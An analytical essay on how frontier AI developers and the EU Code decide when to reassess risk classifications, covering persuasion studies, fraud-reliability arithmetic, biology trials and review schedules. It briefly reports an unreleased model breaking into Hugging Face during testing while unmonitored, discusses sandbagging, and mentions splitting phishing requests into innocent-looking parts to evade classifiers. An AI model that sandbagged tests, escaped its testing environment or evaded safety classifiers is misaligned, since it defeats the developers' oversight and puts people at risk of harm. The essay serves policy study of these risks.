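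In the invented example, the condition about overall risk wouldn't stop either company, because each could show that loosening its safeguards added nothing as long as the other's stayed loose. But if both adopted OpenAI's clause, the last condition would prevent the company with the weaker safeguards from using it, since a company must be more protective than the other to qualify. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision when the Frontier Model Forum surveyed it in 2025, and it committed the company to staying more conservative than the other developer and arguing for regulation.

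OpenAI's clause covers only its Tracked Categories. A team that handles fraud or harassment may also decide that its model adds nothing to what other models offer, but the clause doesn't require it to confirm this, announce the decision or keep stronger safeguards than the worst competitor. The marginal-risk argument therefore faces the strictest conditions for the harms developers already examine most closely, while very little evidence can be enough to leave a lesser harm's classification unchanged.

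### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about persuasion

Persuasion is a useful test of this view because it is ancient, its harms are usually gradual, and two leading developers have classified it differently. OpenAI tracked it as a risk in the first version of its framework. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes that version's definition of the Critical level, which a model would have reached if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests.

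OpenAI gave several reasons for removing persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It also believed that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It was supporting bills in Florida and California on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from), and it sat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group working on the same problem. Lastly, it said that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria, but didn't specify which ones. The most likely are severity, because misleading a voter doesn't kill or injure anyone, and the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because people can change their minds again.

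Removing persuasion from the framework also affected what the public could expect to learn about it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings under the framework with each frontier model, but that promise no longer guarantees any results on persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

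Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but he denies that this excuses OpenAI from doing its part. He objects that persuasion didn't even become a Research Category. OpenAI uses that label for capabilities that it studies because they could contribute to severe harm, but that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. The objection is strong because OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into that category in the same revision. Persuasion's failure to meet the criteria therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI left it off the research list when it stopped tracking it.

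Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later, announcing a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative described a new suite of evaluations that included human participants.

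In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and argues against very costly measures to prevent the theft of a model that reaches it, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Google DeepMind therefore keeps manipulation in its framework but with lighter protection. OpenAI had also appealed to society's role, but apparently as a reason to leave persuasion out of its framework.

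OpenAI partly reversed course in May 2026 in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal duties. The framework defines harmful manipulation as a risk from the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets risk tiers and estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. Legal duties seem to have achieved part of what Mowshowitz wanted, since OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk again, but the company still hasn't published a level of manipulative ability that would oblige it to act.

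### AI against expert persuaders

In April 2025 it was still unclear whether a model could out-persuade a skilled and motivated human. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid participants recruited online.

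The first three experiments dealt with opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the participants who talked to that persuader and the control group, adjusted for each person's first rating.

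The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions. One group was made up of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The last group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

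| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human clearly beat the AI average of 13.9 points. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

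The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when a partner made things up. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of claims from other effects of long, instant replies.

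The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These results don't fit a sharp division between leaps and intensifications. When the AI had to write at the debaters' pace, it only tied with them, so its advantage didn't come from a new kind of rhetoric. On Frazier's account, persuasion would probably remain a familiar problem made worse. Yet this quantitative difference was enough to defeat the experts, and it matters even more for cost. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. A million such conversations would cost £33 million, if there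 were enough canvassers to hold them. At an assumed ten pence each, a million AI conversations would cost £100,000. A small group could then run a campaign that previously needed a large staff, which is a strong case for calling AI persuasion net new in OpenAI's sense.

The study also weakens the claim that persuasion is too vague to measure, but it supports the complaint that resources are scarce. Hackenburg and colleagues needed almost 300 human persuaders and about seven months of data collection, which no developer could repeat in full before each release.

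### Whether the results meet either company's bar

These results don't show severe harm as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it, and the study doesn't estimate how persuasion would lead to deaths or losses on that scale. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

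A vote still counts after the voter's opinion has drifted back, so persuasion can do harm that people can't remedy even when its effect on opinions fades. How much this matters depends mostly on how many voters a campaign reaches. Suppose a campaign draws 5% of voters into persuasive conversations just before a two-candidate election, and 2% of those voters switch from one candidate to the other. Then one voter in a thousand switches, and the margin moves by 0.2 points because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the campaign reached half the electorate, the margin would move by two points, enough to decide a close election. The experiments don't show which of these campaigns is more realistic. They measured policy opinions and small donations instead of votes, and the researchers acknowledge that long, attentive conversations are hard to reproduce when nobody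 pays people to take part.

The evidence comes closer to meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. The AI changed beliefs on all ten issues and in nearly every group of participants, which looks systematic, and a same-day shift of 13 points looks substantial. The company's baseline is a world without generative AI, so debaters and canvassers are a suitable comparison. But giving away part of a £1 bonus isn't a high-stakes decision, and the experiments don't demonstrate additional harm on a severe scale. It's also debatable whether a stream of factual claims is manipulation, although the argument that it isn't gets weaker when the claims are false. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a model has reached the threshold, and because Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", an outsider can't say how far away one is.

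OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tier that the results could reach, but they do bear on the reasons OpenAI gave in 2025 for handling persuasion elsewhere. Provenance labels may be a weak defence against persuasive text, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, earlier research did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. OpenAI has also committed to reviewing its Tracked Categories when it learns significant new information, and evidence that a model out-argues world-champion debaters surely qualifies. The review could reasonably leave persuasion outside those categories, but OpenAI would still have to consider whether monitoring and usage rules are enough when a small group can afford a million conversations.

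## Capability tests as the trigger

The evidence that AI can out-argue champion debaters came from outside researchers, more than a year after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. People who favour a capability trigger want the developer to test each new model itself, rather than wait for others to publish, and to reopen a classification when the model can do something important that earlier ones couldn't. A model must be able to carry out a fraud before anybody can use it for one, so a test before release can give warning before there are victims.

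Fully assessing every small change would be too slow. OpenAI says it can now release better models more often because advances in reasoning add capabilities with less training. A capability trigger therefore needs a rule for which changes are large enough to require a full assessment.

### Google DeepMind's rule

Google DeepMind carries out a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, although it may skip this for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. The main part is a set of early warning evaluations, which test the model for the specific threats the company has modelled and show how close it is to a tracked or critical capability level.

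For later versions of the same model, the company requires another full assessment if both of these conditions hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
2. The company believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. They differ mostly because of post-training, the later and shorter stage that shapes how a model behaves and which tasks it can do. After a post-training run, staff check for material changes using factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run shorter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the levels.

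The condition about justification prevents needless reviews. A version that translates poetry much better has improved materially, but nobody accepted the old version's risks because it translated poetry badly. But the condition works only if staff know why they accepted a risk. In the phishing record, one unwritten reason was that researching each victim took human labour. Staff unaware of that reason wouldn't notice when a new version undermined it.

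Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds a little below its critical levels, because a model can improve between assessments. Suppose, with invented figures, that the critical level is a score of 80 on some test, that models gain 5 points a month, and that three months pass between assessments. The alert threshold must then be 65 or lower, or a model could pass 80 before anyone tests again. In general,

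alert threshold ≤ critical level − (monthly gain × months between assessments)

If progress doubled to 10 points a month, the alert threshold would have to drop to 50. The company says it may adjust its thresholds or test more often when progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan, which usually centres on new safeguards. If the experts find that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This change is sensible if the test was too easy, but it also means that a company can respond to a crossed threshold by changing the threshold.

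### OpenAI's rule and its unfinished revision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff must test a new or changed deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. OpenAI gives these examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
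- a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as letting them train it further or download it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- small updates, and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output), with unexpectedly significant gains in capability.

Every covered model undergoes a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides beforehand which score would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

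The example about small updates is the most useful one for settled harms, but it is slightly circular. Staff can't know that a gain was unexpectedly large without measuring it, so the example only works if they already test updates that the framework doesn't yet cover. OpenAI may well do this, but when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below the High threshold, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

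These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026, and outside organisations are to help with it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but OpenAI did not appear to have published it by early December. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for its safety cases, structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. It was still using the old labels on 5 November, when it rated a specialised hacking model "Critical", up from "High" for the previous one, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, it described safety cases as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's practice seems to have moved ahead of its published framework, and outsiders can still check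 its retesting only against the April 2025 text.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models, which the drafters expected to concern about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs the Code commits to a full assessment before it puts such a model on the market, and to a Model Report that explains to the European AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

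The company must repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. A condition has come about under which, as the company itself wrote in the report, the justification would no longer hold.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its setting allows it to do) have changed materially, for instance through more post-training, additional tools or more computation during use.
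3. People use the model differently, or have built it into other systems, to a material extent.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, make much better tests possible, or suggest for some other reason that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, though it can keep any parts of the old one that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can base these on, for example, time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. Under the Code, a gain in capability is therefore one of several reasons to re-examine a model's risks.

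OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a shorter list of examples, which includes further post-training, riskier use or integration into OpenAI's own systems, and serious incidents. It doesn't mention additional tools, more computation or incidents with similar models. The Code commits companies to lighter tests at appropriate trigger points, whereas OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them. But the document is a public summary, and the full version that OpenAI must show the AI Office may go further.

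### An update that can run a whole fraud

A hypothetical case shows how the three rules differ. A developer post-trains an existing model further. The new version's phishing messages are no more convincing than the old one's, and it refuses openly harmful requests just as often, but it makes fewer mistakes on long tasks. Suppose a fraud takes 50 steps, from choosing a victim to moving the money, and one failed step ruins the attempt. The old version gets each step right 95% of the time, and the new one 99%.

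| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one step | 95% | 99% |
| Success on all 50 steps | 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8% | 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61% |

This update is modest on a benchmark of short tasks, but it is a large gain in capability for a criminal who wants the model to do the whole job.

Under Google DeepMind's rule, the update is clearly a material improvement if the benchmarks include long tasks. It is less clear that the improvement undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk. None of the company's levels covers ordinary fraud. The level for manipulation comes closest, but these messages are no more persuasive than before. Greater reliability might bring the model nearer to the level for cyberattacks, so the company could well order a full assessment. That assessment would cover cyberattacks and leave the classification of fraud unchanged.

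OpenAI's example of a small update with an unexpectedly significant gain fits the case almost exactly. But the update must also have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold in a Tracked Category. The nearest category is again cybersecurity, where the High threshold covers automating whole operations. If OpenAI already classifies the model as High, the existing Safeguards Report may cover that risk, in which case the rule would require nothing new.

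The Code names post-training as one way capabilities can change materially. If such a change undermined a signatory's case for accepting a systemic risk, the signatory would have to reassess before release. According to the chairs who led the drafting, the core of the AI Act's definition is that a systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A fraud that only the best models can complete might meet this definition. It probably wouldn't once many cheap models could complete it, although it would then have many more victims.

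All three rules might lead the developer to test the update, but none clearly requires it to reopen its classification of fraud. The problem is the rules' scope, and a developer could solve it by applying Google DeepMind's two conditions to its records for lesser harms. Staff would run a simulated fraud on each new version and check whether anything in the fraud record depends on the model being unable to complete the simulated fraud.

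### When the model stays the same

Even if the developer has extended each rule to fraud in this way, a capability jump can still come from somewhere else while the old version is on the market. A rival may release a model that completes the fraud, the price of using the developer's model may fall, or somebody may publish a program that helps the developer's model avoid mistakes.

| What has changed | Google DeepMind's rule | OpenAI's rule | EU Code |
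|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own model | Applies | Applies if the gain is unexpectedly large | Applies |
| Only a rival's model | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies after a serious incident or near miss, or if the earlier assessment now looks inaccurate |
| Only the price | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Applies if people's use changes materially |
| Only outside tooling | Doesn't strictly apply, though the company may retest | Probably doesn't apply, though the company reviews its tests "as needed" | Applies if the tools materially change what the model can do |

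A rival's model doesn't trigger retesting under either company's rule, because both rules concern the company's own versions or deployments. Google DeepMind does consider rivals when it judges the marginal risk of a release. But a rival's success may also be evidence about the developer's own model. If the two models get similar scores on general benchmarks and only the rival's completes the fraud, the rival's testers might have been better at elicitation, and that possibility alone would justify repeating the test.

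If a failed attempt costs the criminal nothing beyond its price, his average cost per completed fraud is the price of one attempt divided by the chance of success. At $20 an attempt, that is $250 with the old version (20 ÷ 0.08) and about $33 with the updated one. If the developer instead keeps the old version and cuts the price to 20 cents an attempt, a completed fraud costs $2.50. The price cut helps the criminal far more than the update would, yet every capability score stays the same. OpenAI counts cost when it decides whether a risk is net new, but its examples of covered deployments don't mention price. A very large price cut might count as a significant change in the conditions of use, though that would be a generous reading.

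Outside tools can matter just as much. Suppose the free program checks each step and retries it once if it fails. If the program catches every failure and the second try is independent of the first, the chance of getting a step right rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of completing the fraud rises from 8% to 88%. The old version with this program would do better than the new version without it. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing the model with suitable tools and extra computation, to assess the systems people are likely to build with it. OpenAI tests with the best software available at the time and watches for better methods. Both companies are trying to predict what outsiders will build, and their predictions can go out of date even if no new version of the model is released. The Code is safer here because it explicitly includes access to additional tools.

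### What the tests can miss

A capability test would catch the fraud update before anyone lost money. Once somebody has built the simulation, the test is also fairly cheap, since 100 simulated frauds at $20 each cost $2,000. An outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat it. If the company has set in advance the score that would reopen the classification, it will find an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

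However, a developer has to think of simulating a whole fraud. One who tested only the quality of single messages would have found no difference between the two versions. The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails in all 20 simulated frauds, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. At that rate, a criminal who made thousands of attempts would succeed hundreds of times.

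OpenAI's view that one-off elicitation gives only a lower bound follows from the same difficulty. The old version's 8% was accurate for the tools its testers had, but a free program made it obsolete. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. This is true of tests that measure a necessary skill. For example, a model must be able to keep track of a conversation to run a fraud, but a model with that skill may still fail at moving the money. Such tests are therefore uncertain in both directions, because a poor score may reflect weak elicitation and a good score may concern only one of the skills that the harm requires.

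A model may also perform differently during testing. OpenAI calls this sandbagging if the difference is large enough to invalidate the test, and treats it as a Research Category. It proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI has already had one serious failure of this kind. During testing in 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on an estimate of capability can stay switched off if the estimate is too low. OpenAI has since made its new monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as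 capable as one called Sol, which takes roughly 20% more computation. The trigger is still based on capability, but it is general and doesn't require staff to predict a particular danger.

OpenAI proposed a general measure for the whole industry on 1 December 2026. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested defining these partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

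perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. That makes perplexity a poor trigger for reopening the fraud record. A price cut or a retry program would not change it, and post-training could make a model far more reliable on long jobs without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and a decision to reopen the fraud record would have to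 rest mainly on the harm-specific ones.

### From scores to harm in biology

Even a well-designed test is a poor trigger if its score doesn't track the harm. Developers have studied this link most closely in biology. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices who create a known threat with a model's help, and nobody can test that directly. OpenAI instead tests whether a model can supply critical information at each stage of the process, including how to solve problems in the laboratory, and whether it can use relevant tools.

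In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code, as High in biology. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system met the threshold. OpenAI has since explained in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. In such cases, the trigger for the stricter classification is that tests no longer provide reassurance. That is reasonable when the possible harm is enormous and the tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. But a "High" classification then doesn't mean that anyone has shown the model can give the help the threshold describes.

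A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory. It assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around this estimate included no benefit.

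The trial gives little support to the fear that a mid-2025 model could turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. It is much weaker evidence that the models didn't help. The percentages correspond to about four people completing the whole sequence in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. Small benefits can also multiply. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be 2.7 times as likely. The trial found no sign of so large an effect on the whole sequence, but with so few successes it could have missed one. The trial also compared the models with the internet of 2025, whereas OpenAI's comparison is with the tools available in 2021.

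OpenAI's precaution was therefore defensible when it made the classification, though the trial gives some reason to think it was stricter than those models required. But none of the three rules would require a developer to reopen the classification because of such a result. Google DeepMind's rule requires a gain in capability, OpenAI's requires a new or changed deployment, and the Code's requires grounds for doubting that a risk is acceptable. All three are designed to catch risks that have grown, so a developer that wants to loosen a classification must initiate the review itself.

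The trial's flat result is weak evidence about later models because, as in the fraud example, a long procedure may fail almost every time at one level of reliability and usually succeed at a slightly higher one. Users may also become better at getting useful help. But a novice still has to do the laboratory work by hand, and better advice won't prevent every spill or contaminated sample. The 2025 data can't show how these effects balance. Such trials are also slow. This one appeared more than six months after the models it tested, which is too late to trigger a review of a new release.

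The trial can still help developers interpret their faster tests. A developer could run its automated biology tests on one of the models from the trial and on its newest model, with equally careful elicitation for both. If the scores are similar, the trial is reasonable evidence about the new model too. If the new model scores much higher, the developer can no longer rely on the trial and should reopen the classification.

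## Review dates and failed assumptions as triggers

Anthropic had the same difficulty with slow laboratory trials, which was one of its reasons for changing its own trigger. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

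A developer can set review triggers that don't depend on test scores. It can review a classification on set dates, or write down the assumptions behind the classification and review it when one of them fails.

### Anthropic's move to the calendar

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a time-based trigger since its first version. The September 2023 version required tests after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" and also every three months, according to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical commentary on the next version. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so it rises fourfold if a new training method produces a model that would have needed four times as much computation under the old method, even if the company used no extra chips. The three-month rule was meant to cover improvements made after the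 main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's history that one round of tests finished three days late, and that the extra days made the tests better. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

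By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment in any of three cases:

1. Its performance on automated tests in risky areas had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated.
3. The officer responsible for the policy asked for one.

Otherwise, Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary. It measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no better way to measure such improvements. One objection in the commentary on the 2024 version was that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, when it could have promised an assessment at least every six months.

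The six-month limit may well have been a stricter condition than the fourfold rise in effective compute. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months (12 × ln 4 ÷ ln 9), so the six months would usually run out first.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this rule with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months whether or not it has released a model. Each report sets out the threat models, the evidence about what the AI models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication.

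Anthropic still has a capability trigger alongside its scheduled reviews. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The trigger no longer includes a number. Outsiders could at least ask whether effective compute had risen fourfold, but whether a model is "significantly more capable" is a matter of judgement.

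Anthropic's main complaint about its old thresholds was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that preparing for the next thresholds seemed to put the company's risk assessment under "distortive pressure". If a model crossed them, Anthropic would have to protect it against state-backed attackers, which he thought it could not do in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a strong reason to find that a model had not crossed them. A Risk Report is due whatever its findings, and no finding automatically stops a release, so its writers have less to lose by being frank.

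Williams and Freund describe a drawback of this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it can't keep risks acceptable. They expect that a report which finds an unacceptable risk and still defends the release will cause less alarm than a pause would have. They also object that Anthropic largely assesses its own work, because outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model able to automate AI research and omits important information. They still came to see the new policy more favourably, because they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

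In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz worried that a cycle of three to six months doesn't match the release of models, although the separate analyses partly satisfied him. By August, the pace had made even the coverage date seem old to him. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

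Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but changed his mind after finding that the August report disclosed a good deal of alarming information Anthropic could have kept to itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had run contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters for eleven months. A capability test would not have found this, because the fault lay in a safeguard. A scheduled review can find it, but may take more than one attempt. Anthropic introduced its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, so if these were the filters in question, the eleven months can't have ended before April 2026. The first Risk Report, in February, evidently didn't end the practice.

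None of this would reopen the classification of ordinary fraud. Risk Reports cover catastrophic risks, and the rule about separate analyses covers only chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed the earlier policy's references to cyber operations. A developer that wanted a review date for its phishing record would have to set one itself.

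### What can change between two dates

The right review interval depends on how fast capabilities change. If a measured ability doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

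| Time since the last review | Growth if the ability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| Six months | 2.8× | 4.1× |
| Twelve months | 8× | 17× |

Information in a report is older when its coverage date is earlier than its publication date. If Anthropic publishes reports six months apart, each describing the situation 30 days earlier, then on the day before a new report the public is relying on information about seven months old. If the ability doubles every four months, it will have grown to about 3.4 times the level described in the last report.

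The time horizon grows at a steady rate, but the danger from a particular harm can rise steeply around one point. A horizon 2.8 times as long after six months therefore doesn't make a harm 2.8 times as bad. Suppose a certain fraud would take a skilled person six hours, and the best model's time horizon is an hour and a half. After four months the horizon is three hours, and the model still usually fails. After eight months it is six hours, and the model completes the fraud half the time. Another doubling helps the criminal much less, because the success rate can at most double from there.

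That point may also come earlier than the horizon suggests. A criminal who loses only $20 on a failed attempt can make money from a fraud that works one time in twenty, long before the model reaches the 50% success rate that METR uses. And METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they don't measure whether a pensioner believes a message or whether her bank asks for a second confirmation.

The time horizon is still a reasonable guide to how quickly a classification could go out of date, though it doesn't measure harm. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy sensibly included in each full assessment an informal forecast of whether further training and elicitation would improve the test results before the next round. A team that expects its phishing simulation to start succeeding in five months shouldn't wait six months for the next review.

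Review dates are useful because nobody has to foresee what will change. Staff rereading the record on a set date may notice a cheaper rival or a disabled filter that no test was designed to find. But a scheduled review wastes effort if nothing has changed, and a change can go unnoticed until the next review. If changes come at random times, a review every six months finds them three months late on average, and sometimes nearly six.

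### Writing down what a classification assumes

A developer has to know what would make a classification wrong to reopen it sooner without constantly reviewing everything. Engineers who write safety cases have long worked on this problem. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". If the environment changes, the argument may fail even though the system is the same.

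In most industries, engineers write the safety case before a system enters service and rarely revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the safety case's claims to indicators that developers keep measuring once the system is in service, as makers of self-driving cars do. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim that depends on it needs review. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of indicators for the risk and another for the measures that control it. Both are needed for phishing, since fraud can become cheaper and filters can get worse independently of each other.

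Developers have begun to write such assumptions down. Anthropic's first Risk Report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, assumed that the model had no new capabilities that would cast serious doubt on how the company audits its models for misalignment. Writing this down is useful, but someone still has to decide when a new capability is serious enough to cast that doubt. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further for its stronger safeguards, requiring staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk.

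For the phishing record, the assumptions and their signs might look like this. The limits are invented.

| Assumption | Observable sign | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Researching and writing to one victim costs too much for all but rich targets | The lowest cost of a convincing personal message, with any available model at current prices | It falls below $1 |
| Large campaigns consist of messages that look alike | The share of messages, in a sample from reported campaigns, that closely match another | It falls below half |
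| A request for phishing text looks like one when it reaches the classifier | The share of test campaigns that the safeguards catch after staff split each into innocent-looking requests | It falls below 80% |
| Banks stop most of the payments that deceived customers try to make | The share of such payments that banks report stopping | It falls below half |

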